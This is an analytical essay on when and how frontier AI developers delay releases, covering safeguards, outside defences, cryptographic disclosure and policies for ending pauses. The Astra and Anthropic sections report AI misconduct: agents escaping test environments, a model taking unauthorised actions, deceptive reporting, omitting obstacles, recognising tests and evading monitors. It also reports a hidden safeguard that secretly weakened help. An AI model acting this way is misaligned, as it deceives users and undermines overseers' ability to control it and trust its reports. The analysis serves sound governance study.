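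Reviewers add up the scores and convert the total into one of the five levels, the highest of which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 however broad or easy it is. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if the technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

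Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon technique would presumably score zero too if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct.

This moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but like any measure of marginal risk, it is a poor guide to the overall danger. A jailbreak's score falls whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards. The discoverability score can be zero for a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, even though someone else may have found it independently, as often happens with software flaws.

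### Restricting a skill instead of a model

Fable's release gave the public most of the new model's capabilities but restricted its offensive cyber skills. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly malicious work, such as ransomware. They also block work that both security professionals and criminals do, such as writing exploits and breaking into networks, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking. The classifiers are supposed to allow defensive tasks such as debugging and installing patches, along with many less risky dual-use requests. Vetted defenders could still use Mythos 5 for the blocked work.

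A release with strong safeguards can give most people access to a model while defenders keep their head start. Landolt and colleagues left this option out of their game. When Anthropic made Fable generally available, attackers who couldn't defeat the safeguards still lacked the new exploit-writing skill, so Glasswing's members kept much of their advantage. The members lost more of that advantage in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

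Anthropic also used overly broad safeguards to avoid a longer delay. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The block hurt biologists and doctors most, but less than an outright refusal would have, because a weaker Claude model answered their questions instead.

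On 7 August, after consulting experts and retraining the classifier, Anthropic made these switches to a weaker model about 85% less frequent. Fable could then answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

One of Fable's original safeguards would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models without telling the user, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted by Willison (2026). The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later replaced the hidden safeguard with a switch to an Opus model, according to the change log in its safety report on Fable. Users who don't know a safeguard has intervened can't report a mistake, which makes false positives much harder to find.

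Anthropic later relaxed the hacking safeguards as well. In July, it gave Claude Opus 5 nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5 but let it look for vulnerabilities in source code. It then gave Fable 5.1 similar permission. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that the hacking safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per session for users of its coding tool. Requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it, or search compiled programs for flaws still went to a weaker model. Neither Anthropic nor its outside testers found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

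Anthropic lets users search code for flaws because it thinks defenders gain more from finding them than attackers do. This is most plausible for a company like Mozilla, which can fix what it finds. It is less certain for open-source projects with thousands of unpatched reports, since attackers can use the public model to search the same code. Blocking the model from writing exploits makes these searches less useful to attackers, unless they can write the exploits themselves or use another model to do it.

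### Safeguards for models anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't release it the way Anthropic released Fable, because the classifiers, the switch to a weaker model and the account bans all depend on a hosted service. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so publishing Fable's weights would give everyone Mythos. Davies found that even unaltered open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

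A developer of open weights can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dual-use biology from a language model's training data. The model kept its general abilities but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They then tried to teach the model that knowledge through further training. The protection held for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred steps.

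This result is encouraging for language models, but a determined attacker could train for longer. A model that never learned a procedure may still be able to follow one that a user pastes into the conversation, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have the material.

Filtering looks less durable for models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Developers of such models, including the open-weight model Evo 2, leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses a study of this practice. Scale AI, which took part in the study, says that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective but would not necessarily survive further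 training. One possible reason is that dangerous and harmless viruses share many features, so a model trained on the harmless ones needs little extra data to learn about the others.

Filtering is even harder for hacking, because models seem to pick up this skill as they get better at programming. A developer probably couldn't remove the skill without making the model much worse at writing software. That leaves no proven safeguard for the model itself, so a company that wants to publish a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview would have to wait until the software people rely on can withstand the attacks.

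## When defences outside the model are ready

Claude Fable's classifiers can't stop attackers who download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 instead, so a developer has to judge outside defences separately from its own safeguards. Once attackers have a substitute for the developer's model, protection depends almost entirely on outside defences. Toner's adaptation buffer is the time available to build them.

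### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its damage into five steps. Someone develops the capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. That use may cause an initial harm, such as a break-in, which can lead to wider damage. Withholding a model or adding safeguards changes which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation means reducing the damage a capability causes without changing how far it spreads, and it comes in three types.

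| Type | What it reduces | Attack on a power grid | Release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | How often people attempt the harmful use | Agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | How often an attempt succeeds | AI tools that find and patch flaws | Masks and other protective equipment |
| Remedy | How much damage a success does | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Early detection, vaccines and treatments |

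Bernardi and colleagues offer the power grid examples as illustrations and don't argue for any one of them. The pathogen examples are measures that Toner suggests, sorted here into the same three types.

The three types multiply each other's effect:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If avoidance cuts the number of attempts by 30%, defence cuts the success rate by 30%, and remedy cuts the damage per success by 30%, the expected damage falls to about $34 million. This assumes that the attackers don't switch to other targets. If a bank improves its security and the same gang attacks a water company instead, the bank's gain may not reduce the total harm to society.

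### Seven indicators

A developer that says it is waiting for outside defences should also say what it is measuring. Bernardi and colleagues want someone to monitor whether each adaptation works but propose no numbers to track, so the indicators below are partly new.

| Indicator | Where it comes from | What would be adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical flaws patched | Anthropic publishes a count for all reported flaws | Nearly all, in software that many people depend on |
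| Time from fix to installation, against time from fix to exploit | New comparison of existing estimates | Most machines have the fix before an exploit exists |
| Share of small operators covered | New | Most can install fixes, or isolate what they can't fix |
| Share of DNA orders screened | Toner names the defence, the measure is new | Practically all, worldwide |
| Time to detect an outbreak | The same | Early enough to contain it |
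| Stocks of protective equipment | The same | Enough to last until factories raise output |
| Time to a vaccine | The same | Short enough for the other defences to hold until then |

### Hacking: patches, installation and small operators

Patching in open-source software is far from adequate. Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May, and about 12% of all reported flaws by November.

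Installation is at least as large a problem. Suppose users install a fix at a steady rate over *I* days, and attackers need *E* days to turn the fix into an exploit. For *E* no larger than *I*, the share of machines still exposed when the exploit arrives is:

share exposed = 1 − *E*/*I*

If installation took 63 days, as Landolt and colleagues assumed, and attackers needed 30, about half the machines would still be exposed. Silvanovich now estimates that attackers need zero days, which would leave all the machines exposed. Even if attackers took a full day, every user would have to install the fix within about 27 hours to keep the exposed share below 10%. Browsers that update themselves may come close to this, but a water company that has to stop its pumps to update a controller won't.

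Small operators are probably the furthest behind. By June, Project Glasswing included roughly 200 organisations, at most about 0.1% of the defenders that Anthropic thought would eventually need such tools. Access has widened since, but it is only a rough proxy for readiness, because a hospital is no safer with a long list of flaws if it has nobody to fix them.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories also said AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years."

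Counting defences can also mislead, because some fail under attack. In a June statement, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told company boards that "it is not enough to have controls" and that the controls must work in a real incident, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports. An operator could test its controls with a drill, such as restoring its service from backups while a hired team attacks the network.

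### Pathogens: screening, detection, equipment and vaccines

A DNA company that screens its orders checks whether each one matches a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Raising the share of screened orders from 80% to 95% may do little to stop determined attackers, because they can order from any firm they know ships without checking. Screening would still stop careless attackers, but it would stop determined ones only if every supplier screened its orders.

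Early detection matters because infections multiply. If they double every three days, detecting an outbreak 15 days sooner means the response begins five doublings earlier, with about a thirtieth as many people infected.

Equipment and vaccines depend on each other in a similar way. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days in future pandemics. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, a single case could grow to infect everyone on Earth in that time. So even a vaccine that met the goal would come too late without masks and early detection. If hospitals hold a one-month supply of masks and factories need four months to raise output, staff will have no masks for three months.

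Partial progress on defences against hacking is useful, because a company that fixes a flaw in its own controllers is safer even if its neighbours do nothing. Gaps in biological defences, however, endanger everyone, since an outbreak that starts in the least prepared country can spread to the others. Early access to a model also directly speeds up patching, but it does little to help stockpile masks. Waiting for outside defences is therefore at best a workable condition for releasing hacking capabilities. For pathogens, a developer will probably have to rely for years on blocking the capability.

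### Cryptography, where the defence already exists

Browsers and servers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to prove their identity. Its security depends on mathematical problems that should take too much computation for an attacker to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the ones in common use, so the US standards agency NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

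On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no vendor can patch them, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

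Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publishing the details did not harm defenders. The December weaknesses, however, were in systems that people were using.

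This is an unusually clear case for waiting for an outside defence, because the defence already exists and the remaining work is to replace what is currently deployed.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. NIST (2026) advised organisations to start with high-risk and critical systems.

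Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA advises operators of national security systems to list every public-key algorithm they use and deal with equipment that cannot be updated. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that larger versions of established algorithms may serve as a stopgap. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) referred organisations to its existing timetable.

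The internet company Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 because AI had sped up the research. The deadlines still stretch over several years.

| Who | What they have to finish | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Use quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
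| Cloudflare | All its systems | End of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US agencies | High-value systems | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures |
| British organisations with critical systems or sensitive data | The most important work | 1 January 2031 |

The row for US agencies uses Matishak and Martin's date of 2035 for finishing the whole federal transition. Otto gives 2030.

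A single connection can also be only partly upgraded. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of connections from human users to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum protection for key agreement. But those connections still rely on older certificates to prove who is at the other end.

Certificates are slow to replace because adding new ones isn't enough. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root (the master certificate that vouches for others) can exploit any device that still trusts that root, even if the device also trusts the replacement. A useful indicator would therefore count the devices that have stopped trusting the old root, not those that support the new one.

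Some of the damage may also be irreversible, because adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. If a hospital finishes its migration in 2029 and its records must stay private for 20 years, the old encryption has to hold until 2049. Keeping an attack secret for two years protects those records only if nobody else finds it for another 20 years.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

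Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports responsible disclosure of discoveries that threaten deployed systems, especially when defenders need time to respond (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

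She gives less weight to the risk of theft. A laboratory that finds an attack has created something a spy can steal, perhaps years before the spy's own government would have found it. Whether the research is worth that risk depends on how far behind other countries' models are and how much defenders do with the warning. Cloudflare's new deadline is some evidence that they do act on it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also thinks that telling AI companies to stop such research would be unwise and wouldn't work.

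Even careful disclosure can help attackers, because they can read the same advice that tells defenders what to replace. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst read the same list and was less sure, since the agency's earlier guidance had already excluded those curves. If Valsorda is right, attackers could learn from the list where to look. They would still have to find the attack, but that is easier than searching everywhere.

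Saying less also has drawbacks. Soghoian complains that the government won't name the weak encryption and that "panic is an expensive way to do major IT upgrades." Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The advice to migrate is the same either way, so the secrecy mostly prevents people from deciding which systems to replace first.

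### Why the wait might never end

If cryptography is the easy case, the others will probably be hard. NIST writes the standards, software companies implement them, manufacturers build them into equipment, and hospitals and utilities decide when to buy the equipment. Nobody controls the whole process, and AI developers have almost no control over any of it. Bernardi and colleagues expect this kind of difficulty. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm, and that adaptation also needs capable institutions and often international coordination.

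There is no natural threshold at which defences count as ready. Whether it is enough to protect 73% or 95% of a network's connections, or whether every power station must replace its controllers first, depends on what the unprotected systems do and how good the attackers' models have become. A level of protection that was adequate for one model may not be enough for the next.

Patching under Glasswing shows how a condition of this kind could become harder to meet over time. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers fixed about three reported flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix 90% of the flaws already reported, even if no more were reported. A developer that promised to wait for 90% would in effect have committed to something close to a permanent ban. Its release would also have depended on volunteers who never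 agreed to the arrangement.

Attackers won't have to wait that long, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. The lag could be longer for breaking cryptography, since the two companies used unreleased models, but it would have to be several years to extend past the government deadlines.

### Whether a deadline forces preparation

One reply is that defenders prepare *because* a date is coming, as software vendors did under Project Zero's disclosure deadlines. Hurst describes how this works in an ordinary purchasing department, where a buyer can cite a public advisory when a colleague asks why a contract requires updatable cryptography. Vendors that want to bid then have to move the work forward.

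Hurst also gives the best counterexample. The US government told its agencies to secure their internet domain names with a system called DNSSEC by December 2009. The agencies had guidance, a pilot to practise on, and a deadline for submitting their plans. Nearly 17 years later, some federal domains still lack DNSSEC, according to NIST.

The difference may be the consequence of missing the deadline. When a vendor misses Project Zero's, the flaw is published and the vendor has to explain itself to its customers. The agencies that ignored DNSSEC seem to have faced nothing so immediate. If defences were not ready by a dangerous model's release date, the harm would often fall on people who did not cause the delay. When a software company is late with a patch, it loses some reputation, but the hospital that runs its software loses its records. Small operators may also lack the money or staff to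 go faster, and a deadline helps them only if someone pays for the work.

Deadlines work even less well for biological defences. A developer can credibly tell software vendors that a model will be public in six months, but it can't credibly tell health ministries that it will start helping people make pathogens by then even if they haven't bought enough masks. Governments can still set deadlines for DNA screening or for filling stockpiles, but they would have to penalise anyone who misses them.

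## Who ends the delay, and by what rule

Work on outside defences has no natural end point, and a developer can always spend another month on its own safeguards, so someone has to decide when to stop waiting. The delay can end when the developer meets a condition, when a set date arrives, when others already have the capability, or when an authority gives permission.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | How someone can game it | How it can fail to end | How it can end too soon |
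|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The developer, that its safeguards or the outside defences are good enough | Choose an easy test, or test new versions until one passes | The condition is out of reach | The test misses the danger |
| Date | Anyone who wants more time, that it is needed | Announce a "delay" that ends on the planned launch day | Someone keeps extending it | The protective work runs late |
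| Others have it | The developer, that attackers can already use a substitute | Cite a substitute that only experts can use | No rival releases an equivalent | One careless rival releases it early |
| Permission | Usually the developer, that the authority should approve | Lobby the officials, or show them only favourable evidence | Officials see no advantage in approving | Officials give in to political or commercial pressure |

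The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the model is still released under a date rule but usually stays private under the other three.

A developer can game a release condition without meaning to, by testing new versions of a model until one passes. Suppose each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer tests ten unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. After a failed test, the developer should therefore explain what went wrong before testing another version.

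A fixed date for ending the delay is easier to check, and it gives defenders a reason to hurry, as software disclosure deadlines do. But it doesn't depend on how much progress they have made. Waiting until others have the capability lets the least careful supplier set the timing. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release have the same weakness.

An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will get the blame, while few people notice the benefits lost when an official blocks a model. This makes officials cautious. A government that wants to please an industry or stay ahead of another country has an incentive to be less cautious.

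### Two pauses in virus research

Biologists have tried two of these rules. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, said they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and their precautions, and to let governments review their rules.

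The pause was initially set for 60 days, but the researchers kept waiting after that without a new deadline. In January 2013, after a little over a year, 40 researchers declared it over because, they wrote, its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. By then the World Health Organization had issued laboratory safety guidance and several governments had reviewed their requirements. The researchers asked colleagues not to restart in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, including the United States, which published its funding rules the next month.

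The people whose own experiments were on hold judged whether the pause had met its aims. Meeting those aims required governments to review the rules, but didn't require anyone to show that the work had become safer. The pause covered only new experiments, and both teams published their original results in full during 2012.

The US government began the second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let about half of the affected projects continue.

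This pause had no end date. The government first commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked an advisory board for recommendations. In January 2017 the White House said a funding agency could resume once it adopted a process for reviewing such experiments before paying for them. The health department adopted one in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, more than three years after it began.

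The government met its condition, but again the condition required only that a procedure exist. Few projects went through the new review in the following years, and critics complained that the department kept its reasoning secret. The pause also applied only to work funded by the US government, so foreign and privately funded laboratories could carry on.

Both pauses lasted much longer than a few months of safety work would, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand who would decide or what evidence would be enough. An AI developer whose capability lead lasts four to seven months has too little time to settle those questions after the delay has begun.

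### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's if-then commitments are meant to settle in advance who ends the delay and by what rule. The "if" is a capability that serves as a tripwire, and the "then" is a set of protections. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky explains that the "if" is difficult to apply. The ideal test for help with biological weapons would be an uplift trial in which novices tried to make a real weapon, but nobody can run such a trial safely.

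Developers mostly use tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does poorly on the easy test probably can't do the real task. If the model does well, the developer can't rule the capability out but hasn't confirmed it either. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the commitment applies once a model seems close to the tripwire, even if it hasn't clearly crossed it.

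Even an easy test can give a misleading result. Testers may underestimate a model if they prompt it badly or give it too few tools, or overestimate it if it has memorised similar questions. The "then" half is difficult too, because a poor red team may approve inadequate safeguards.

A voluntary commitment is also weak because the company can rewrite it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy among the features these policies share. Three leading companies have changed their conditions for halting since Karnofsky described them in 2024.

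| Company | Condition in 2024 | Later condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only if the risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a High-capability model (April 2025) | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Put release on hold, or add other protocols, if protections aren't ready | The safety case is adequate for every critical capability level the model has reached (2025) | An internal governance body |
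| Anthropic | Pause as needed until the safeguards for the model's safety level are ready | No general promise to pause, but regular public reports on overall risk (February 2026) | Company leaders |

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This fits its view that one company's pause achieves little if others continue, but it weakens the company's own promise.

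OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its strictest rule for models that reach Critical, the highest capability level. The company must sufficiently minimise the risks of these models during development, even if it has no plans to release them. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's advice, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. "Sufficiently" is a matter of judgement, so two honest people could apply the rule to the same test results and disagree.

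### Why OpenAI held back Astra and then released it

OpenAI's Astra models were the first major test of that Critical rule. The delays covered training, internal use and release at different times.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks | Its research systems needed better containment |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new controls | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking |
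| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | The new requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra in stages | The safeguards were sufficient |
| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standards |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | It had applied its strongest safeguards so far |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reached its August conclusion only the night before. OpenAI acted while still in doubt, as Karnofsky recommends, and confirmed the Critical rating more than three weeks later. The decision was cautious about Astra, but it came late as a containment measure, because OpenAI's test agents had already escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber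 risk*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some conditions for resuming work that were specific enough for an engineer to check. Programs that run code written by a model need strong isolation, and one compromised program must not be enough to reach the internet. Automated monitors must also watch all of Astra's tool use. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

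That last rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It also requires monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing being monitored. The company moved safety research to the new systems first, so the pause delayed that work less than the rest.

The conditions for releasing Astra were less clear. OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model behaved as intended, and found some in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the same test. But when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged the risk acceptable partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Six days after the launch, the company added a warning that an absence of observed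 failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. A few days is long enough to catch a serious fault in the service but too short for those organisations to patch much software.

OpenAI then decided not to release its own next model. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the model had not met safety standards. The concerns were whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately told them what it had done. These faults can harm well-meaning users, so stronger safeguards against criminals would not have fixed them.

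This was real restraint, but OpenAI probably gave up less than it would have by holding back GPT-6 Astra. Customers could keep using the September model, so the company went without an upgrade rather than without its main product.

It is only partly clear what changed by November. OpenAI released a new model, applied stronger safeguards, and made the model refuse more high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak. But the system card's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes no clear improvement in behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

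Those comparisons are with the September model, not the one OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and still no better than GPT-6. If so, the standard was roughly "no worse than what we already sell". That rule is defensible for an upgrade, but it lets the whole series stay at a level that was only just acceptable. Leaving out known obstacles also resembles the reporting fault that had worried people about GPT-6.1.

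Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, thinks similar scores amount to losing ground, because models get better at recognising tests and their tasks get harder. OpenAI could answer this by publishing GPT-6.1's failing results next to GPT-6.2's passing ones. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the fault or a later version happened to pass.

OpenAI set itself a stricter aim for training before it released GPT-6.2. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration. Publishing them would at least make the standard harder to change between versions.

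### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic had also paused before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in the summer. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. News reports disagree about what the company delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports a delay to the public release, along with limits on employees' use of the model. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), reports a training delay of at least six weeks.

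Amodei's account supports Johnson's on what was held back. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. He does not mention training in either statement, so the Associated Press may be describing a separate measure or may have confused training with release.

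The delay lasts six weeks from the announcement, until 11 January 2027, but Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Anthropic has to reconsider the delay by that date, which is an improvement on an open-ended pause. But Anthropic itself judges whether the progress is satisfactory, and it could be satisfied too early or never.

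Outsiders may be able to judge the decision better than they could judge OpenAI's. Anthropic has given staff from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They could report whether the classifiers had improved by January, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings, but they can't extend the delay.

The two parts of the delay also need different evidence. Better misuse classifiers are a reason to end the delay to public release, but they provide little evidence about whether employees can safely give a model broad access to the company's systems. That depends on how well monitoring catches actions the model takes on its own.

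### What governments require before release

The US federal government moved towards a permission rule in 2026 without clearly adopting one. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* describes the order as providing for government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before a developer gives them to trusted partners, and for government oversight of who those partners are.

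The 30 days come before the trusted-access stage, not before the public release, so a developer that uses the whole period also delays the defenders who would otherwise start patching. The limit stops an official from delaying a model indefinitely by failing to act, but it is useful only if the government can't use another power to continue the delay when the time runs out.

The government had other powers, and ten days after the order it imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the government cited national security concerns without defining them. A developer can't satisfy a condition that nobody has stated, and Anthropic could end the suspension only by negotiating.

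OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in two steps, starting with a limited preview during which it kept testing the model and coordinating with partners. It rated the model High for hacking and for biological and chemical risks at both the preview and the wider launch, so the case for opening access rested on the safeguards and the extra testing. The UK AI Security Institute had broken those safeguards in every round of testing, so OpenAI can't have required that experts be unable to break them.

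State laws mostly leave safety decisions to companies and require them to disclose what they decide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They don't need anyone's approval to release a new frontier model, but by the time they release it, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role outside evaluators played in it.

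Under SB 53, a company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is harder to break than a numerical limit.

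OpenAI describes its practices in two documents, which it treats as overlapping. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) is meant to explain how those practices fit California's law and the European code. The Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further than the law. Keeping the documents separate may leave the more demanding promises outside what California can enforce.

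New York's RAISE Act originally barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature agreed to drop this condition for release and bring the law close to California's. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, instead requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

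The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to setting a condition for release. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must set the criteria in advance and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time they release it. The company still makes the first judgement, but the European Commission can demand more evidence and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

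Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the AI Act are mandatory. The European approach therefore resembles self-assessment with a later check. It lets a careful company release without waiting for an official, but the check may come too late if the company has published the weights.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November plan for US legislation would add an earlier waiting period. A company that trains a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training.

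The wait resembles Patel's proposal but doesn't require the company to release the model first. It gives evaluators time to study a model before that model can influence its successor, so it mainly guards against loss of control. It would help software vendors only if they also had access to the model during the wait.

A delay of 60 to 90 days is long for an AI company. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, though the rule might not have counted the new model as much stronger. Anthropic is trying a two-week delay on its own. A company that waited the full 60 to 90 days while its rivals did not could fall behind by a whole release, which is why Amodei wants a law.

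Like other date rules, a fixed period could end before evaluators have had time to find a problem, and a company could avoid the wait by claiming that its model was not "much stronger". Amodei therefore also wants a condition. Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow AI down, a limit on computing for AI research and a ban on training or releasing models until they have matching safeguards, and was more enthusiastic about the ban. The ban rewards a company for making its technology safer, whereas a limit on computing applies however careful the company is.

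### Company judgement and political discretion

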